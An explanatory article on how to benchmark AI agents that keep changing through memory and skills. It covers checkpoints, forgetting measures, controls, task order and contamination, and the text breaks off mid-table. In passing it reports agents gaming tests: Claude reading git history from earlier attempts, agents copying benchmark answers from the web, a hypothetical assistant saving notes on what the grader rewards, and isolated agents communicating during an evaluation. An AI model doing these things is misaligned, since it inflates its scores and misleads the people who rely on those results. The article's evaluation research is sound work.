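# Evaluating AI agents that keep changing

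## Why is one benchmark run not enough for an agent that changes itself?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, and using each result to choose the next action. The language model is called the base model, and the software that gives it instructions and connects it to tools and memory is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent tests the two together, so the score depends on both.

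Some agents keep nothing between jobs, while others carry forward material such as notes about a user, files, or rules for ordering the work. This material is the agent's persistent state. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides it into memory (records and facts) and skills (knowledge of how to do something). A self-evolving agent is one whose own experience changes something it keeps and uses in later tasks.

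Suppose an office assistant prepares a monthly expense report. In January it finds that the finance system rejects receipts in one file format, works out how to convert them, and saves the steps as a short procedure. In February it reads the procedure and converts the receipts at once. The base model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both months, but the saved procedure makes the assistant a different system in February, and not necessarily a better one. If the finance department replaces its software in March, the procedure starts causing errors.

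Companies already offer agents of this kind. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called "dreaming" that periodically reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the memories. Developers choose whether the revisions take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them. Dreaming also pools lessons across agents, so one agent's work can change another agent's state. Harvey, a company that uses the feature for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. That figure comes without a learning curve, so readers can't tell whether the gain was still growing or had already peaked.

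In a survey of August 2025, Fang and colleagues define self-evolving agents as autonomous systems that keep optimising their own components through interaction with their environment, in order to adapt to changing tasks and conditions while preserving safety and improving performance. They propose three laws for such agents, in strict order of priority:

1. **Endure.** The agent must stay safe and stable through every modification.
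2. **Excel.** Subject to the first law, it must preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks.
3. **Evolve.** Subject to the first two, it must be able to optimise its own components as tasks, environments or resources change.

The order of the laws affects testing. An update that speeds up the office assistant's expense reports but makes its calendar work worse breaks the second law, and a tester who checks only expense reports will miss the violation. The first law is even more demanding because it applies to every modification, so Fang and colleagues treat safety as an ongoing requirement that one certification cannot meet.

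### What a benchmark score assumes

A standard agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for grading each one. The tester puts the agent in a fresh environment, gives it a task, and grades the outcome, for instance by running tests on the code it wrote. Then the tester wipes everything and starts the next task. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, careful testers run each task several times. The final score is usually an average, such as the share of tasks the agent completed.

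Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment, since leftover files or exhausted memory can make many attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also inflate a score. In some of the company's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from earlier attempts.

For an agent without persistent state the whole procedure is sound. The same system meets every task, the order of the tasks makes no difference, and the average estimates one stable quantity. None of this holds once the agent keeps what it learns. The notation of Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, makes the problem easy to see. Let $\Pi_j$ be the agent as it stands when it meets task $T_j$, let $\tau_j$ be the record of what it does there, and let $r_j$ be the feedback it receives.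 A self-evolving strategy is a rule $f$ that turns these into the next version of the agent:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

If $U(\Pi_j, T_j)$ is the agent's score on task $T_j$, the designer wants a rule $f$ that maximizes the sum of these scores over the whole sequence. A benchmark that resets the agent measures the average of $U(\Pi_0, T_j)$, which is how well the starting version does across all the tasks. The tester could reset to a later version each time, say $\Pi_{50}$, but the score would still describe a single version. Neither score contains any information about $f$, the part that makes the agent self-evolving. A self-evolving agent breaks the assumption that the thing under test stays the same from one task to the next. It also breaks the assumption that tasks are independent, since its result on the tenth task depends on the first nine and the order in which they came.

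A tester can clean the environment without erasing the agent's memory. In Anthropic's example, the git history was in the environment and revealed earlier work on the same task. The expense procedure, however, is part of the agent's own state, which a test of learning should examine. The distinction is less clear when an agent stores a test answer in its memory, because this is contamination, the leaking of test material to the agent.

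In their discussion of safety, Fang and colleagues observe that most current evaluations are "snapshot-based", meaning that they assess an agent at a single point in time. They call for benchmarks that follow safety, alignment and robustness over an agent's whole life. Among their future directions, they ask more generally for real-world benchmarks and protocols that are based on interaction and assess agents repeatedly as they change. Their survey does not provide a schedule of tests, a rule for what to reset, or a procedure for deciding whether an update has done harm.

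Other researchers confirm this. *SEA-Eval* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that five of the best-known agent benchmarks (WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentBench) all use the single task as their unit of evaluation. Gao and colleagues catalogue 34 benchmarks and label only four as long-horizon. They would still keep snapshots, which remain useful for setting a baseline or comparing two designs on equal terms. A longitudinal evaluation can consist largely of snapshots if the tester takes them at several points and compares them.

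### Two agents with the same final score

A hypothetical example shows what a single score misses. Two agents work through the same sequence of 100 tasks, keeping their state from one task to the next. After every 25 tasks, the tester saves a checkpoint, which is a frozen copy of each agent's state, and runs it on a fixed set of separate probe tasks. Neither agent is allowed to learn from the probes.

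| Tasks completed | Agent A: score on probes | Agent B: score on probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 25 | 62 | 72 |
| 50 | 65 | 80 |
| 75 | 67 | 76 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 |

A tester who measures only at the start and the end will report that both agents improved by ten points, and will have no reason to prefer either. The middle rows show that Agent A is still improving, while Agent B learned much faster but then lost half of its gain, and nothing in the table suggests that the loss has stopped. This difference matters to anyone choosing one of them for another hundred tasks.

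Agent A is not necessarily the better agent. B averages 71.6 over the five checkpoints and A averages 64.8, so B may well have done more useful work so far. Developers could also try to fix B by returning to its checkpoint at 50 tasks and finding out which later updates lowered its score. They could not identify this option from the final score alone.

Each score on the curve is also uncertain. If the probe set holds 100 pass-or-fail tasks, each score has a standard error of four to five points, and B's fall from 80 to 70 is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference between two such scores. The tester would want more probes or repeated runs before calling it a real loss. A total score also doesn't show which tasks account for the loss. B might have become slightly worse at everything, or it might have forgotten one kind of task completely.

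### Five goals and three time horizons

The most developed scheme for sorting out these questions comes from a survey by Gao and colleagues, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. They define a self-evolving agent somewhat more narrowly than people do in everyday use. The agent's updates must come from its own experience and have a lasting effect on how it acts, and it must have some way to explore or learn on its own initiative. They admit that full autonomy is still an aspiration and include weaker cases, which would cover the office assistant. They set five goals for evaluation.

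| Goal | What the tester wants to know | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Does the agent improve at a kind of task as it gains experience? | Success rate after each round of experience |
| Retention | Does it keep earlier abilities after learning something new? | Forgetting; backward transfer |
| Generalization | Does what it learned help on unfamiliar tasks? | Success on kinds of task absent from its experience |
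| Efficiency | What does the improvement cost? | Cost per point gained |
| Safety | Does it pick up harmful behaviour as it changes? | Share of tasks completed without breaking a rule |

Retention needs the most care, and Gao and colleagues judge it the worst served by existing benchmarks. They give two formulas for it. Write $s_i(t)$ for the agent's score on task $i$ once it has completed $t$ tasks, and $b_i(t)$ for the best score it has reached on that task between first doing it and that point. Then

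$$\text{Forgetting}(t) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\bigl(b_i(t) - s_i(t)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Backward transfer}(t) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\bigl(s_i(t) - s_i(i)\bigr)$$

Forgetting measures how far the agent's performance on each old task has fallen from its best. Backward transfer measures how much that performance has changed since just after the agent first did the task, so a positive value means that later learning helped with earlier tasks.

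Suppose, in another invented example, that the office assistant learns three jobs in turn. On expense reports, the first job, it scores 80 just after learning them, 85 after the second job and 65 after the third. On calendar work, the second job, it scores 70 at first and 74 after the third. Forgetting is then the average of 20 and 0, which is 10. Backward transfer is the average of −15 and +4, which is −5.5. Backward transfer shows a smaller loss partly because the gain on calendar work offsets some of the loss on expense reports, so a tester who reported it alone would understate how much the assistant had lost. Both formulas require the tester to retest old jobs, which is impossible in a benchmark that runs each task only once.

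An agent's measured efficiency can depend heavily on when it is measured. Cost-per-gain divides the total cost so far by the improvement over the starting score, with a small constant added to the improvement to avoid dividing by zero. If Agents A and B from the earlier example each use one unit of cost per task, then after 50 tasks A's cost-per-gain is 10 units per point and B's is 2.5, but after 100 tasks both are 10.

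Gao and colleagues combine the five goals with three time horizons. Static assessment is the usual test of an agent at a single point in time. Short-horizon assessment follows an agent over a few attempts at the same task or similar ones, which can show quick adaptation but reveals little about forgetting. Long-horizon assessment follows an agent through a long and varied sequence of tasks, and the agent keeps its memory, tools and any weight changes throughout.

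They also propose a protocol for the long horizon, which Fang and colleagues left open. The tester limits the resources the agent may use to change itself, at each stage and in total, and sets a policy for how much its memory may grow. The tester also saves checkpoints, repeats old tasks on a schedule, and logs each decision to update and any human help. The results should include a matrix of learning and forgetting instead of a single average.

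This is still mostly a proposal. Gao and colleagues' worked example is EvoAgent, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps its experience across 67 tasks, and its developers reported its success and efficiency, but they published no measure of forgetting and did not track its safety over time. Gao and colleagues knew of no benchmark that would catch safety drift, a decline in safe behaviour caused by an agent's own updates.

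### Early attempts: StreamBench and LifelongAgentBench

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), which appeared before either survey, took seven existing datasets, on subjects from database queries to medical diagnosis, shuffled each into a fixed random order, and gave an agent the questions one at a time. After each answer, the agent learned only whether it was right or wrong. Methods that used this history generally beat methods that treated every question separately. The better ones stored only correct answers. On medical diagnosis, one such method raised average accuracy across three models from about 53% to 71%. Keeping wrong answers too was riskier, and one method that put recent attempts into the prompt, including failures, lowered the score on Python programming from 37.7% to 33.8%.

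Wu and colleagues ranked the methods by a single average over the whole sequence. This reasonably measures how well an agent has served its users so far, but on a similar average, the declining Agent B scores higher than the improving Agent A. The tasks were also in random order, so none was deliberately placed to prepare the agent for a later one.

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) links its tasks so that experience with one can help with the next. Its 1,396 tasks cover databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and tasks within each group share skills. The agent does them in a fixed order. Earlier benchmarks often ran tasks in parallel to save time, which does no harm when the agent is reset but leaves a learning agent without a definite history. *LifelongAgentBench* also separates resetting the environment from resetting the agent.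 After each task, it destroys the database table or operating-system container but lets the agent see records of its own past successes.

The effect of those records depended on the task. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, success on the database tasks rose from 19% with no past records to 78% with 64 of them. On the operating-system tasks, it rose from 43% to 50% with four records, stayed there with 16, and fell to 42% with 32. On the knowledge-graph tasks, it rose from 28% to 35% with one record and was 33% with four, but with 16 the system ran out of memory. Zheng and colleagues blame irrelevant material and the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

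The model is old, and larger ones can process far more text, so the particular numbers are mainly of historical interest. But an agent's accumulated experience may still bring no benefit. Newer benchmarks such as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) also follow agents through long streams of tasks, and *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) found that updates to an agent's persistent state did not necessarily improve its later work.

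## How can a benchmark show that an agent learned from experience?

An agent's score can rise over a stream of tasks without any learning, because the later tasks are easier, files left over from earlier work contain part of the answer, or the agent gets lucky. To credit the rise to experience, a tester needs to know what the same agent would have scored if it had learned nothing. Testers can measure this with a non-evolving control, which is the same agent doing the same tasks with its updates switched off. EvoPathBench, the benchmark that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* introduced in September 2026, compares every learning agent with such a control, as does FinEvo-Bench, a benchmark of financial casework.

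### Testing frozen copies along the way

In EvoPathBench the agents trade in a simulated market modelled on real price records. Trading suits the purpose because the designers can reverse a market rule whenever they like and score every decision in money. One learning episode lasts 24 market steps, and the agent places orders at three of them. Afterwards it sees its result and may update whatever it keeps, such as a list of rules or a written guide to trading. The base model and tools never change. The procedure runs as follows:

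1. The tester saves the agent's starting state as checkpoint $K_0$.
2. The agent works through five learning episodes. After each one it has a chance to update itself, and the tester saves another checkpoint, $K_1$ to $K_5$.
3. At each of the six checkpoints, the tester runs a read-only copy of the agent on held-out probes, from which the agent cannot learn.
4. The control goes through the same stream and the same probes without updating.

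The benchmark has 1,800 streams, divided equally among three kinds:

- An accumulation stream gives the agent five episodes of one kind, for instance markets with a steady trend. The probes then check whether it can handle new episodes of that kind.
- An interference stream gives it two episodes of one kind and then three of unrelated kinds. The probes check whether it still has the first skill.
- A reversal stream gives it three episodes under one market rule and two under the opposite rule. The probes check whether it drops the old rule.

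Each probe receives a score $Y$, which is the agent's return on its starting money, less penalties:

$$Y = \frac{W_T}{W_0} - 1 - 0.01N - 2\max(0, D - \bar D)$$

Here $W_0$ and $W_T$ are the agent's wealth at the start and end, $N$ is the number of trading limits it broke, $D$ is its largest fall from a peak, and $\bar D$ is the largest fall allowed. An agent that ends 3% up but breaks one limit scores 0.02. The published gains are evidently these scores multiplied by 100, since without that scaling a gain of 1.6 would mean beating the control by 160% of starting wealth in 24 steps. A gain of 1 is therefore one percentage point of starting wealth.

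Write $Y_k$ for the agent's score at checkpoint $k$, $Y_k^{\text{control}}$ for the control's score on the same probe, and $Y_k^{\text{off}}$ for the agent's own score when the tester hides its learned state from it. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over probes and runs. Two of the measures concern gain:

$$\text{Evolution gain}_k = \mathbb{E}[Y_k - Y_k^{\text{control}}]$$

$$\text{State-use effect}_k = \mathbb{E}[Y_k - Y_k^{\text{off}}]$$

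The evolution gain is how much better the learning agent does than the control. The state-use effect is how much worse the agent does without the material it saved. If the agent really learned from experience, both should be positive.

For retention, the tester compares the score at $K_2$, when the agent has just practised the skill, with the score at $K_5$, after the unrelated episodes:

$$L = \max(0,\, Y_2 - Y_5), \qquad \text{Extra retention loss} = \mathbb{E}[L] - \mathbb{E}[L^{\text{control}}]$$

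The loss $L$ is the amount by which the score fell, or zero if it did not fall. Because rises don't offset falls, random variation alone produces a positive average loss, so the tester subtracts the control's loss.

Rule revision is the improvement on the reversed market after $n$ episodes of contrary evidence, less any change in the control:

$$\text{Revision}_n = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y_{3+n} - Y_3) - (Y_{3+n}^{\text{control}} - Y_3^{\text{control}})\bigr], \qquad n = 1, 2$$

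### Gains on familiar tasks, less on shifted ones

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* compares nine ways of carrying experience forward, using two base models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. The table gives five of them. SkillBoost, SkillOpt and SkillGrad revise a written guide after each episode. Context only shows the agent its recent history, and Single-Evidence Memory turns single episodes into rules. "Shifted" probes change how the agent sees the market or whom it trades against.

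| Method | Gain, similar probes | Gain, shifted probes | State-use effect | Extra retention loss | Revision after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 | −0.207 | 0.284 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 | 0.528 | 0.414 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 | −0.219 | 0.619 |
| Context | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 | −0.685 | 0.021 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 | −0.312 | 0.716 |

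SkillBoost shows the strongest evidence of learning. It beats the control on both similar and shifted probes, and it does worse when the tester removes its guide. SkillOpt does fairly well on similar probes but falls below the control on shifted ones. Its state-use effect is also about zero, so its gain is hard to attribute to what it wrote down. Seven of the nine methods beat the control on similar probes, but only four do on shifted ones.

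In the retention results, the control's score fell between $K_2$ and $K_5$ in 23.6% of cases even though it had learned nothing it could forget, so a lower score alone does not prove forgetting. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its average drop was 5.6 points, against 3.1 for the control. In the worst tenth of its paths, the average loss was 12.7 points, against 7.5 for the control. SkillOpt's forgetting was therefore concentrated in a minority of paths, and an average over all paths can easily hide it. Eight of the nine methods lost less than the control, which probably reflects steadier trading more than good memory.

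No method reliably revised an outdated rule. None of the revision effects stayed statistically significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when a study tests many at once. Single-Evidence Memory has the highest figure mainly because it started so low. It was 0.628 points below the control just before the contrary evidence arrived and 0.088 points above it two updates later.

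Part of the trouble was choosing which updates to keep. In a separate experiment, an agent wrote several candidate guides and used practice cases to pick one. Stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent then passed over a better candidate 16.5% of the time, up from 0%. With either set of rules, the practice results agreed with the held-out results only about 56% of the time.

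### Keeping old work is different from learning

EvoPathBench's episodes stand alone, so an agent with no memory can still attempt each one. In an office, a later job often depends on a file or a decision from an earlier one. *EvoLink-Bench* (November 2026) builds such links into its streams, and this complicates the control. If the tester wipes everything between tasks, the agent loses its files along with its lessons. The benchmark therefore has three conditions:

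- Reset wipes the agent's files and its state before every task.
- Frozen keeps both but switches off the updates that would follow each task.
- Evolving keeps both and allows those updates, if the agent has a way of making them.

The Frozen score minus the Reset score gives the value of keeping earlier work. The Evolving score minus the Frozen score is meant to give the value of learning from that work. Retries contribute little to either difference, because an agent may submit up to three answers to a task under all three conditions, and its learner, if it has one, runs only after the last answer.

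The tasks come in two levels. In knowledge tasks, the user states a rule once, and the agent must later apply it, including any corrections, without a reminder. In capability tasks, the agent practises a kind of work, such as data analysis or training a small model, and then gets an unseen task of the same kind. Scores run from 0 to 100. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the base model, the agent OpenCode scored 36.37 points higher on knowledge tasks under Frozen than under Reset, but only 0.07 higher on capability tasks. An agent that has lost a rule can't apply it, but it can still solve many capability tasks from scratch.

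The gap between Evolving and Frozen is less orderly:

| Agent and base model | Knowledge tasks | Capability tasks | Evidence of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −6.74 | +14.77 | Frequent saved changes |
| Prime Agent, GPT-6.1 Terra | +22.95 | −0.56 | Has a learner; changes not audited |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness, GPT-6.1 Terra | −3.04 | +7.65 | Has a learner; changes not audited |
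| Hermes, DeepSeek V4 Flash | +6.35 | +13.85 | Has a learner; no saved change on record |
| DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash | +4.97 | +7.71 | No learner enabled |

Prime Agent's gap is positive at one level and negative at the other, and the signs are reversed with a different base model. This may mean an update that helps an agent remember facts can interfere with its practical work, and vice versa.

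The last row makes that reading hard to rely on. DeepSeek Harness had no learner enabled, so Evolving and Frozen were in effect the same condition, yet it scored 7.71 points higher on capability tasks under Evolving. A gap of that size can evidently arise without learning, and Adaptive Auto-Harness's gain of 7.65 points is no bigger. Hermes gained 13.85 points with no saved change on record, nearly as much as Prime Agent gained while changing its state constantly. DeepSeek Harness serves as an unintended placebo test, and most of the reported gaps are not clearly beyond what could arise without learning.

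*EvoLink-Bench* describes the differences it reports as observations, not as effects of learning, and acknowledges these limits. The DeepSeek runs came from several versions of the software, the agents did not have certified equal budgets, and there were no repeated runs from which to calculate the uncertainty. Different base models also faced different selections of tasks. The study never removed a saved lesson to see whether later success depended on it.

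### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) studied how much an agent's score can change by chance, using two established memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory saves reusable step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from both successes and failures, and looks up the relevant ones for each new task. The agents used GPT-5-mini, now an old model, on three sets of web-browsing tasks, and the researchers ran every setting three times from start to finish.

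On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs of the agent without memory were 4.4 points apart. With ReasoningBank, the difference was 7.8 points. Across two methods and twelve groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. One would expect this from an agent that builds on its own past, because an early accident can enter its memory and affect everything afterwards.

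On WebArena, the best known of the three task sets, average success rose from 54.8% to 56.3% with ReasoningBank. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). This result does not establish a benefit, but three runs are too few to rule out a small one.

The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena's default order happens to run from easy to hard. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% after roughly the 150th, so a learning agent can practice on easier tasks before it reaches the harder ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that involve images.

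*Beyond Endpoint Performance* reports the same problem on a smaller scale. SkillOpt gained 5.6 points with five episodes in their original order and lost 3.9 with the order reversed. SkillBoost lost 0.2 in the original order and gained 5.9 in reverse. A benchmark that used only one order could have ranked either method higher, depending on which order it used.

Ye and colleagues read the saved memories and partly blamed underspecification, meaning that the model that writes the memories has too little information about the task or the agent's environment. Its memories often included advice to use an API, which lets programs exchange data directly, although the agent could only operate a web browser. In another case, a map site failed to load, so the agent estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate sometimes passed, and the agent saved the method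 and kept using it. The earlier in a run this happened, the more of the agent's later tasks were affected.

The researchers then gave the memory-writing model the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks, and a warning against methods the browser could not carry out. This recovered 31% of the loss under shuffled orders. The agent still did worse than it would have with no memory, so underspecification explains at most part of the loss.

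### What success rates leave out

An agent can also learn to do the same work with fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. *SEA-Eval* tracks token use alongside success as each agent does one task three times and then two variations on it. On the easy tasks, GenericAgent succeeded 95.0% of the time and OpenClaw 96.7%, so success rate alone barely distinguishes them. GenericAgent's token use fell 68%, from about 199,000 on its first attempt to 64,000 on its third. OpenClaw used 1.9 million on its first and still used 1.1 million on its third. On individual tasks, it used up to 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent.

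The researchers treat falling token use as the sign of genuine learning and call OpenClaw's record "pseudo-evolution". The trend is more informative than the level, because OpenClaw used many of its tokens to send the same long context repeatedly, which is unrelated to learning. The trend can still mislead, since OpenClaw's average token use fell by about 41% over the three attempts although its use on a typical task hardly changed. An agent that has merely memorised an answer will also use fewer tokens on an exact repeat, so variations of the task are a better test. GenericAgent's token use rose again on those, to 96,000 and then 140,000, but stayed below its starting level. Comparisons with the other agents are weaker, since some benefited from caching, some faced a time limit, and Codex ran on a different model.

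Learning can also destroy abilities that the new tasks don't use. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found such losses in all four of the places they looked where an agent can change: its workflow, skills, model weights and memory. In the workflow experiment, agents that adapted to complex customer-service tasks kept adding checks to their procedures until the checks rejected good actions. In the skills experiment, the agent's library had limited room, so new skills in number theory pushed out older ones in geometry.

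Their remedy penalises updates that disturb whatever supported earlier successes. After adapting to the complex tasks, ordinary agents solved 41.8% of the simple ones, while agents with the remedy solved 52.8%. Because both figures were measured after adaptation, they show how much the remedy helped, not how much ability the ordinary agents had lost. The agents with the remedy also solved more of the complex tasks, 33.4% against 23.9%, so in this case preserving old abilities did not reduce performance on the new tasks. The effects elsewhere were smaller. For memory, the remedy cut the average retention gap from 2.3% to 0.7%.

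### The minimum design

A tester who wants to claim that an agent learned from experience needs to do at least four things:

1. Run the same stream with updates on and with updates off, keeping the files, base model, tools and budget the same in both.
2. Test read-only copies on held-out probes before the first update and at several later points. The probes should include old tasks as well as new ones that differ in more than surface detail.
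3. Confirm that the agent's saved state really changed, and repeat the final probes with that state switched off.
4. Repeat the whole stream several times and in several orders, and report the spread. Repeating only the final test measures the noise in one version of the agent and misses the noise in how it came to be that version.

EvoPathBench comes closest to showing that an agent learned from experience, though it varied the task order for only three methods in a small side experiment. EvoLink-Bench has no repeated runs and no test with the learned state removed. Ye and colleagues repeated and shuffled their task streams, but scored the agents on the same tasks they were learning from.

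The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. The p-value for ReasoningBank implies that its success rate on WebArena varied by a little over one point from run to run. With that much variation, a tester would need roughly ten runs with memory and ten without to detect a true gain of 1.5 points four times out of five. A gain of five points would need far fewer. The main EvoPathBench experiments, which covered ten configurations and two base models, used 1.84 billion tokens, at a list price of about 36,000 yuan. Repeating everything ten times would cost about 360,000 yuan, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

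## How can a test stay valid when the tasks, the surroundings and the agent all change?

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they don't help if the agent already has the answers. Contamination can happen during training, if the training text includes the test. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test.

### Answers on the open web

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate three levels of leakage:

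- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include a link that reveals the benchmark, such as its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.
- **Question-context leakage.** The agent opens a page that has the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage.** The page has both the question and the answer.

The main agent tested was Tongyi Deep Research, which searches the web over many steps. It was given six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set taken from Indian entrance exams, it found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions. Right after it found one, the accuracy of its provisional answers rose from 19% to 79%. These figures overstate the gain because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong. When the agent saw only a link to a benchmark, its accuracy tended to fall, so the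 number of suspicious links is a poor measure of how much a score is inflated.

The highest reported inflation is about 4 points, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The figure matches the gap between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions where no benchmark link appeared (20.8%). The agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add two points at most, so some of the gap probably arose because the questions without links were harder.

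Leakage can also be common but make little difference to scores. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It already scored 97% without web search, and scored 99% with it.

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, measured the effect of closing these routes. Their safeguards block sites known to host benchmarks, remove search queries and results that contain a benchmark's name, and stop the agent from reading local answer files. They counted a run as leaked only if a pattern search flagged it and a language model confirmed that the retrieved page matched the question. Across five agents that do well on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the leakage rate ranged from 2.1% to 11.2%. With the safeguards on, overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 had the largest overall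 drop, from 63.4% to 58.3%. Its score on its leaked questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%.

A blocklist covers only the sites its makers thought of. Wang and colleagues caught one agent copying an answer from Chegg, a homework site that a filter for dataset pages would miss. Some agents in *Glasseek* also reached records of how earlier agents had solved the same questions.

### Answers in the agent's own memory

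A self-evolving agent can also carry answers from one test to the next. Suppose a tester gives the office assistant the same 50 expense problems in January and March. In January the assistant gets a total wrong, receives the correct figure as feedback, and saves it. In March it passes by looking up the saved figure, which a web filter would not have prevented.

The assistant might also save a note that the grader gives marks for a summary table. A note about scoring does more damage than a saved answer because it also works on new problems. The assistant's score will rise even if its expense reports are no more accurate.

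Read-only copies prevent an agent from learning during the final probes, but a benchmark of learning has to include feedback on some tasks. The tester can keep those tasks separate from the probes, grade the probes by criteria the agent has never received feedback on, and search the agent's saved state for test material. Agents that share lessons, as Anthropic's dreaming feature allows, also need to be kept apart, because a test taken by one could contaminate another's memory. Testers need to check this separation, since the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an evaluation.

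### Tests that keep changing

A dynamic benchmark makes saved answers less useful by replacing, rewriting or hardening its tasks over time. Writing good tasks by hand is slow, so Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, use agents to do it. Their method, TRACE, starts from an existing task:

1. One agent studies the task, looks for what makes it difficult, and proposes ways to make it harder.
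2. Another agent carries out a proposal with real tools and records each step. It then writes a new question that fits the solution it has found.
3. A checking agent repeats every tool call, compares the results with the record, and reviews the logic. A separate solver then tries the question without seeing the solution. If it succeeds reliably, TRACE rejects the question as too easy.

One original task was to look up the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. After two rounds, it had become a calculus problem about making the best fish containers from five square metres of metal sheet, with a weight limit on each container.

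Guo and colleagues applied the method to GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 45.5% on the original tasks to 26.0% after one round and 17.4% after two. The success rates of the other three models, all now old, also fell in both rounds. But at the hardest of GAIA's three levels, GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 19.2% to 37.5%. This rise means little, because the published percentages are consistent with there being only eight tasks at that level in the second round. On AIME-2024, a set of competition math problems, the score of the strongest model tested fell from 94.0% to 71.7% after four rounds.

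Harder tasks could explain this drop in scores, but so could wrong answer keys. Rejecting every question the solver gets right raises the share of wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key looks unsolvable and is kept. Repeating the tool calls catches some errors, but the same base model proposed, built and checked the tasks, so it could miss its own mistakes.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses recent facts instead. Each of its 335 questions depends on something published in the 90 days before its makers built the benchmark. They took events from six regularly updated databases, on subjects such as films, sports, earthquakes and software flaws, and removed famous events and any whose details might still change. People then wrote questions that take several steps to answer. Reviewers checked each answer, looked for older pages that revealed it, and dropped any question that any of three people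 could solve within 30 minutes.

Without web search, no model scored above 2% on the new questions. On the older BrowseComp, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without search in at least one of four attempts. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, each 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last place to sixth.

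This protection is temporary because later models will train on the same facts, and a self-evolving agent can save them after a single test. The makers of such a benchmark must therefore keep issuing new editions, which makes it hard to compare scores over time.

### Comparing scores across different tests

A frozen copy of the agent can link two editions of a test. In an invented example, an agent scores 60 on a set of tasks in January. By June the agent has changed, and it scores 55 on a new set. The tester also runs a frozen copy of the January agent on the June tasks.

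| Version of the agent | January tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|
| January copy | 60 | 50 |
| June version | not tested | 55 |

The agent seems to have lost five points, but the comparison divides the change into two parts:

$$55 - 60 = (55 - 50) + (50 - 60) = 5 - 10$$

The test became 10 points harder and the agent became 5 points better. This conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- The January copy has not changed. It has the same base model, saved state, tools and budget as before. If a company updates a model without changing its name, the copy is no longer frozen.
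- Neither version has seen the answers. If the January agent had found some of them, its score of 60 was too high, and the June tasks will look harder than they are.
- The copy's saved state has not gone out of date. If the finance department replaced its software in March, the January copy may fail tasks that would be no harder for a new agent. Running an agent with an empty memory on both sets would help separate harder tasks from outdated knowledge.
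- The June tasks are a fair sample of the agent's work. The June version may have improved at what they cover and become worse at something else.

The size of the test matters as well, and 100 pass-or-fail tasks in each set would be too few to establish either change.

### When the surroundings change

Some benchmarks change an agent's surroundings on purpose. In *EvoArena*, each task belongs to a chain in which the general goal or setting stays the same while the details change. In one chain, the agent must publish the same web page each time, but the publishing method, file location and permissions change between versions. In another part of the benchmark, a simulated user who likes hard hikes gets injured, avoids hiking for a while, and later prefers gentle walks.

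Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, report the accuracy of individual steps and of whole chains, averaged here over eight models:

| Part | What changes | Size | Step accuracy | Chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
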